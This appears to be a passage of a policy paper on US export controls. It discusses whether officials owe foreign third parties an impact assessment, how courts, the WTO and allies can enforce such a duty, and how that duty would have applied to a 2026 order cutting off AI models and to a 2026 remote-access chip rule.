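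Advance notice causes this problem, but officials can assess a control's effects without giving notice, using customs records, company accounts and earlier license applications. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), from a US commission on AI and national security, recommended that BIS seek feedback from its technical advisory groups before controls on emerging technologies take effect, partly to avoid counterproductive ones. However, a toolmaker consulted in confidence has a reason to ship quickly before the ban. Officials can reduce this risk by asking companies every year how much they depend on a product, whether or not a control is planned. The resulting estimate will still be worse than one based on open consultation.

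Officials who have already decided to act may treat the assessment as a form to fill in. But the pulp mill shows that an assessment can change the terms of a project that goes ahead. Uruguay's agency found that the river already contained too much phosphorus and nitrogen. It accepted the discharge only with "compensation for any increase" above the standard, and the mill's authorization required a compensation plan. In 2008 the company and the state water authority agreed to treat the nearby town's sewage. The project's international lender also required independent monitoring, so the assessment was probably not the only reason for these measures.

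In June 2026, a short assessment could have shown that the order would also cut off Americans. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that customers of a cloud AI service register with details such as an email address, and there is no warehouse or shipment to inspect. Knowing this, officials might have limited the order to certain uses or asked for stronger safeguards first. If they wanted the models offline for everyone, as Christakis suspects, the assessment would have changed nothing.

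The most disputed claim is that states owe outsiders such an assessment. Governments answer to their own citizens, and in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) the International Court of Justice accepted that a state may generally end trade relations unless a treaty requires otherwise. A critic can also reject the comparison with pollution, because a polluter damages something its neighbor already has, while a state that refuses to sell a chip only keeps its own product.

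That objection is convincing when a government declines to sell a new product to a foreign buyer. It is much weaker when the United States uses the foreign direct product rule to stop a Japanese company from selling a machine it built in Japan, because Washington is then regulating someone else's trade and the company has no vote in American elections. Cutting off a service that people already rely on falls in between. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries dependent on such services negotiate guarantees of access, and a government that gave such a guarantee would owe the effort because of its promise.

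A government might also accept the duty out of self-interest. In 1979 Congress told the president to weigh the country's "international reputation" as a supplier. Foreign customers may be less eager to replace American products if they see that the US government considers their losses. Self-interest is a less demanding reason than moral obligation, but it gives little protection to a small country with no alternative supplier.

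### A two-page assessment of an equipment control

In October 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to many more types of chips and chipmaking equipment (The Republic of Agora, 2025). One provision brought sales of ASML's NXT:1980Di lithography machine under US law when the buyer would use it to make advanced chips.

The first page of an assessment would give the facts and estimates. The table compares what officials could have written in September 2023 with what later became known.

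| Item | Possible entry in September 2023 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | ASML directly; machines from Japan exempt because Japan already controls them | The Netherlands controlled the machine itself from September 2024 |
| ASML's dependence on China | About 15% of equipment sales in 2022 | 40% in 2024 |
| Blocked sales | 1.5% to 4.5% of ASML's equipment sales | No public estimate for this provision alone |
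| Early orders | Likely, because buyers expect more restrictions | Other economies' equipment exports to China rose by an estimated 74% after the November 2023 measures, probably partly for this reason |
| Retaliation | Possible; China began licensing gallium and germanium exports in August 2023 | China banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024 |
| Allied factories in China | Little effect while BIS's special permissions last | BIS replaced the permissions with annual licenses for 2026 |

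The range for blocked sales is based on an illustrative assumption that 10% to 30% of ASML's equipment sales to China were machines of this type for advanced factories. China accounted for about €15 of every €100 of ASML's equipment sales in 2022, so the loss would be €1.50 to €4.50 per €100. ASML could have given officials the real share in one meeting, or officials could have estimated it from Dutch export records.

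An official who reported only this loss would have badly misjudged ASML's next year, because its sales to China rose. The estimate of blocked sales could still have been right, because other orders could easily outweigh a few lost ones. The assessment should therefore estimate blocked sales and early orders separately, and say that officials are less sure about the early orders.

The second page would compare BIS's options of applying the control at once, allowing deliveries under existing contracts, or giving the Dutch government a fixed period to adopt its own control. Waiting would have left the licensing decisions with the Dutch government from the start, but the Netherlands took about 11 months to act, and Chinese factories could have bought more machines in the meantime. Officials would explain their choice and state, there or in a classified annex, how many extra machines they expected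 each option to let through.

The assessment would end by setting a date, perhaps six months later, to compare its estimates with ASML's accounts and Dutch customs data. Officials would also decide in advance what result would make them reconsider the control. For example, they might reconsider if ASML lost more than 4.5% of its equipment sales and Chinese factories bought similar machines elsewhere, because the control would then be costing an ally more than expected while achieving less.

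## Whether such a duty can be enforced

Congress could require officials to assess how an export control will affect third parties, but under current law almost nobody outside the US government could make them comply. American courts overturn export controls only for extreme errors. Cases at the World Trade Organization take years, and its appeal stage has not worked since 2019. Allied governments have had more success with political pressure, which favors those with bargaining power. Such pressure helped end a set of US controls in 1982 and the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025.

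### What American courts can review

People harmed by a federal rule can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and a judge can strike the rule down if it is arbitrary or if the agency skipped a required step. But the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts export controls from the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, according to *Title 50* of the U.S. Code.

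Courts had more room to review export control decisions before 2018, when ECRA exempted them from APA review. The 1979 export law contained a similar exemption, but that law lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency economic powers. In a case from that period, the D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that the Commerce Department had not argued that its decisions were exempt from APA review.

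A challenger can still claim that the agency acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers. The D.C. Circuit set out the test for such claims in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Congress must not have expressly barred all review, the challenger must have no other way to get it, and the agency must plainly have broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. The court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

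Changji, a Chinese textile company, sued after BIS put it on the Entity List in July 2020 over alleged forced labor, which it denied. It argued that the Entity List provision in ECRA refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights. The judges answered that another provision lets the Commerce Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. They ruled in July 2022, two years after the listing, and decided only whether to suspend it while the case continued.

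In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx asked the D.C. Circuit for a looser test for judicial review, since the Export Control Reform Act rules out review only under the Administrative Procedure Act. The court refused, three years after FedEx sued.

Under these rulings, whether a duty can be enforced depends on its wording. If a statute told officials to "consider" effects on third parties, they could say they had done so, and a judge would have no clear breach to find. If it said that no control may take effect until officials publish an estimate of how many foreign companies it will affect, a missing estimate would be a clear breach, though the judge still would not decide whether a published estimate was any good. The duty would also have to be in a statute, because the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency acts ultra vires when it breaks its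 own regulations.

A successful plaintiff could get the control stopped but would receive no money for past losses.

The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) still expects courts to uphold broad national security judgments in Entity List cases. That seems right, because the D.C. Circuit also relied on a separate tradition of deference in foreign affairs.

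Judges can be stricter when Congress has not limited their review. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president's emergency economic powers did not authorize his tariffs, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Even in that case, almost nine months passed between the first court ruling against the tariffs and the last.

### Constitutional claims and foreign plaintiffs

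ECRA does not stop companies from suing over constitutional rights. In 2026 a federal court ruled for Anthropic in its challenge to the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The court found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Such rights protect a company from unfair treatment but do not require officials to consider its foreign customers.

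Foreign plaintiffs are in a weaker position because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights. A hospital in Manchester would therefore have little basis for a due process claim if it lost an AI service without a hearing. It could try an ultra vires claim, since the D.C. Circuit heard Changji's on the merits.

It would also have to show that the control caused its loss. Honda would have struggled to do so in 2025, because several decisions by others came between the US rule and the chip shortage. The distant customers whom an assessment would help most would have the weakest cases. Congress could get around this by giving anyone the right to demand the published assessment. The plaintiff's injury would then be the missing document, which is much easier to prove.

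### The lawsuit over the June 2026 order

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued on June 23, is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

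MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued in its complaint that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and other laws, and that its contract gave it the right to use Fable 5. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which US emergency powers law protects.

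Legion dropped the case after the models became available again. One of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The government might well have won. The best argument against the order is that using a model is not an export, but that argument rests largely on BIS's own regulations and past guidance, which count for little under the ultra vires test. Legion would have had a better chance if it could show that officials had skipped the procedures that ECRA itself requires for interim controls on emerging technologies.

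The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. As part of the British government, the institute was unlikely to sue in Washington, and it could ask British ministers to call their US counterparts.

### The dispute over remote access

BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and it had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. Critics of the November 2026 rule can therefore argue that BIS has taken a power it had asked Congress to grant.

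That argument may carry less weight in court than in public. Changji also pointed to a pending bill that would have granted the disputed power. The judges replied that a bill can settle a legal argument without implying that the agency was wrong, and that an unenacted bill creates no clear prohibition.

Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls. It helps BIS that the license requirement applies to chips bound for a data center, because chips are clearly goods. ECRA also defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, so BIS can argue that an operator makes such a transfer by switching from local to Chinese customers.

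The requirement for operators that already serve large Chinese customers is more vulnerable. These operators must obtain a license within 90 days even if they buy no new chips and change nothing. WilmerHale points out that BIS has not identified which prohibition this license would lift. BIS's claim that some rentals were illegal before November 2026 is also open to challenge.

An operator could contest that claim if BIS tried to fine it, because ECRA keeps formal hearings for civil penalties. But companies usually settle. FedEx paid $370,000 and later $500,000 over alleged violations, and both times gave up its right to go to court. A Malaysian operator would also be suing the agency whose license it needs by February. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have sued over the rule.

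### The World Trade Organization

Only governments can bring WTO cases, so a Malaysian cloud company would have to persuade its government to bring one. Malaysia could argue that the license requirement breaks the GATT's general ban on restricting exports. The United States would rely on the exception in Article XXI for action that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests.

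The United States has long argued that this wording leaves the decision entirely to the state using the exception. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It held that panels can check whether one of the listed circumstances exists, such as a war or "other emergency in international relations". It also held that a state may largely define its own security interests, but must do so in good faith, and that the measure must be a plausible way to protect them.

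Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was an emergency and the restrictions plausibly related to it. The case took about two and a half years.

Under that reasoning, the United States would have to show an emergency and a plausible link between it and the controls. Tension with China over Taiwan might qualify, and limiting Chinese companies' access to computing power is clearly linked to it. The license requirement for a Brazilian company with only Brazilian customers has a weaker link, although the risk of diversion might be enough. A panel applying this test would not ask whether Washington had estimated Brazil's losses.

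China filed a WTO complaint about the October 2022 chip controls that December, but four years later there has been no ruling. Even a ruling might not bind the United States, which has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since 2017. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case, so a losing government can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved indefinitely. The United States did this after panels rejected its security defense of steel and aluminum tariffs in December 2022. The EU, Japan and others have set up a substitute appeal process, but the United States has not joined.

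If China or Malaysia did win, the WTO could authorize that country to retaliate until the United States changed the measure. Retaliation would not compensate anyone for losses already suffered.

### European courts and the Nexperia case

Courts in allied countries can review their own governments' export controls, but they cannot overturn an American rule, because states are generally immune from each other's courts when they act as governments. In a 1995 case over Germany's refusal to license the export of an industrial furnace to Libya, the European Court of Justice accepted that governments may restrict dual-use exports for public security. In a companion case, it left national judges to check whether such restrictions were proportionate.

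A company such as ASML could ask a Dutch judge to annul a Dutch control. A South Korean customer that lost its supplier would have more trouble showing that the control directly concerned it. If the judge referred a question to the European Court of Justice, the answer would typically take well over a year.

In the Nexperia dispute, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam reviewed Zhang Xuezheng's management, not the minister's order, so the case did not test how judges review emergency economic measures. The court suspended Zhang within days of the directors' petition. The minister later suspended the order during talks with China, not because a judge had found it disproportionate.

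The Enterprise Chamber could act quickly because it had power over the company and could remove its chief executive. A judge who can only tell a government to reconsider has much less immediate influence.

### The 1982 pipeline dispute

In December 1981, Poland's communist government declared martial law. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and restricted exports of American oil and gas equipment to it. At the time, Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and several of them used turbine technology from the American company General Electric.

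On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licenses. The extension applied to goods made abroad, much as today's foreign direct product rule does, and covered contracts that companies had already signed.

Allied governments told their companies to ignore the 1982 American ban on supplying equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, from complying. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. When Dresser France shipped the first of them in August, the Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology. Its parent asked a federal judge in Washington to intervene, but he refused immediate relief.

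In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic equipment to a French buyer for shipment to the Soviet Union. The court found no basis in international law for applying the American controls to the sale. Sensor could then tell the American government that a court had required it to deliver the equipment.

Reagan lifted the controls on November 13, 1982, less than five months after extending them. He presented the decision as part of an allied agreement on trade with the Soviet Union, but France denied having joined it. The controls had also become hard to defend because European companies were delivering the equipment anyway. In 1985 Congress limited the president's power to break existing contracts through foreign policy controls, but that limit disappeared when ECRA replaced the old law.

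The allies won because the companies were on their territory and already had much of what they needed to fill the orders. TSMC and ASML are in a weaker position. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to keep servicing machines in China, the United States could cut off the American components that ASML puts in every advanced machine, including light sources made in San Diego. ASML would then lose far more than its business in China.

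An order like Britain's would have been useless in June 2026, because no British company had a copy of Fable 5 to keep running.

### Blocking laws and allied retaliation

The EU turned the 1982 approach into a standing law in 1996. Its blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with listed foreign laws and lets them recover damages caused by those laws. The list covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not chip controls.

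The EU's blocking statute did not keep large European companies in Iran. After the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the EU added the restored American sanctions to the statute's list of foreign laws that European companies must not obey. The companies left anyway, because they could not risk losing the American market. If the EU also listed the foreign direct product rule, ASML would face European penalties for obeying the rule and American penalties for breaking it.

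Since December 2023 the EU has also been able to retaliate with trade restrictions when another country uses economic pressure to force a policy change. The MATCH Act would be a plausible target because it would threaten the Netherlands with American controls unless the Dutch government adopted its own. The European Commission has up to four months to examine a case before member states decide whether it amounts to coercion. Each member state would weigh its own trade with the United States in that decision.

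Objections work better when American companies share them. Governments in several regions opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, as did Nvidia and AMD, and Microsoft's president told senators that the rule had signaled to 120 countries that they could not count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. BIS dropped the rule four months after publishing it. The remote-access rule exempts American-owned buyers, so the big American cloud companies have less reason to complain on behalf of their local competitors.

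### Congress, auditors and public records

ECRA requires the president to notify in advance one committee in each house of Congress of proposed changes to the export regulations and to explain their purpose. Congress could require that explanation to include an estimate of the effects on third parties. The notice requirement covers only changes to the regulations, so it would not apply to a private letter such as the one to Anthropic.

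Congress can also cancel a rule by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, so canceling a rule that the president supports normally takes two-thirds of both houses.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can report that an agency broke the rules, but it cannot make the agency obey. The GAO examined BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO's decision distinguished ordinary enforcement choices from blanket policies that in effect suspend a regulation. Pillsbury warned companies that the rule was still legally in force, but BIS did not enforce it.

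Outsiders can request documents themselves under the Freedom of Information Act, because ECRA's list of exemptions omits that act. In October 2025 a federal judge ruled that BIS had not justified withholding records about its listing of the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its Japanese subsidiary, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). BIS could still offer better reasons for withholding them.

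The Freedom of Information Act helps only if someone wrote an assessment. It would also not cover some of the people who drafted the remote-access rule. The Treasury Department must answer requests, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1996 that the National Security Council does not have to.

### Applying the duty to the two measures of 2026

The workable version of the duty would let officials act first in an emergency and publish a summary within a week. The June 12 order would have gone ahead, and a summary would have been due on June 19. By then officials could have listed who had lost access, including the British institute testing the models.

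The duty would have mattered most on June 26, when the Commerce Department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It would have required officials to ease the order for comparable allied teams too, or explain in writing why not. Officials may have had a good reason to exclude those teams, such as doubts about how well they guarded their accounts.

Such a duty should not cover every private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department fairly regularly uses letters to restrict chip sales to particular parties, and that the June order was unprecedented in its breadth. The duty could apply only to letters that affect customers in many countries, so a letter stopping one shipment to one Chinese factory would need no assessment.

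The remote-access rule was less urgent. It gave existing operators 90 days, so officials could have published estimates before November 19 without defeating its purpose. In Germany or Japan, where only the data center control applies, a short check would probably have been enough.

Most of the work would have concerned the five countries. Officials would have had to estimate how long local buyers would wait for licenses and explain why a Japanese-owned data center in São Paulo needs a license when an American-owned one does not. They would not have had to justify the limit on Chinese tenants, who are the controls' intended target.

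The duty would also have to cover countries and license requirements added later. Greenberg Traurig notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also lets BIS impose license requirements by letter. Without an assessment each time, officials could publish careful estimates for five countries and then add a sixth without any.

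### Courts, publication, expiry and standing licenses

The duty can be enforced without lawsuits. The table compares court review with three designs that don't require a lawsuit, using example limits of 14 days for emergency orders and 180 days for rules.

| Design | What happens if officials do nothing | June 2026 order | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court review | The control stays until a judge stops it | Probably over before any ruling | Final ruling perhaps two or three years away |
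| Publication | The control has no legal force without an assessment | Summary due June 19 | Estimates due before November 19 |
| Expiry | The control ends | Decision on renewal due June 26 | Decision on renewal due May 18, 2027 |
| Standing licenses for allies | Approved allies keep their access | Vetted allied teams keep Mythos 5 | Vetted allied buyers need no separate license |

Court review is the slowest option, but it is the only one that lets an outsider force officials to answer. It would work best alongside publication, with the judge checking only that the assessment exists and covers the required points. A judge could decide that in days without reviewing anyone's view of the security risk, but would have to accept an assessment that was only two vague pages long.

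With an expiry date, officials who want to keep a control have to act to renew it. But renewal can become a formality. After the 1979 act lapsed, presidents issued yearly renewals, until 2018, of the emergency that kept the export regulations in force. Expiry can also weaken a control, because a Chinese company that expects the limit on rentals to end in May may wait. A bank financing a Malaysian data center, meanwhile, has to plan for both renewal and expiry.

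Standing licenses do the most for the people they cover because they prevent the interruption rather than just explain it. The American-owned buyers in the five countries already have a similar arrangement, provided their suppliers submit monthly reports. BIS could offer Japanese or French companies the same terms if they accepted inspections.

BIS can withdraw the authorizations it grants, as it did in 2025 when it ended the open-ended ones held by Samsung and SK Hynix. A standing license would therefore need a minimum notice period before withdrawal, with an exception for proven misuse. It also would not help a company like Honda, which needed no American license and would not have known to ask for one.

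BIS could issue standing licenses and put expiry dates in its rules under the powers it already has. Making publication a condition that courts can enforce would take an act of Congress.
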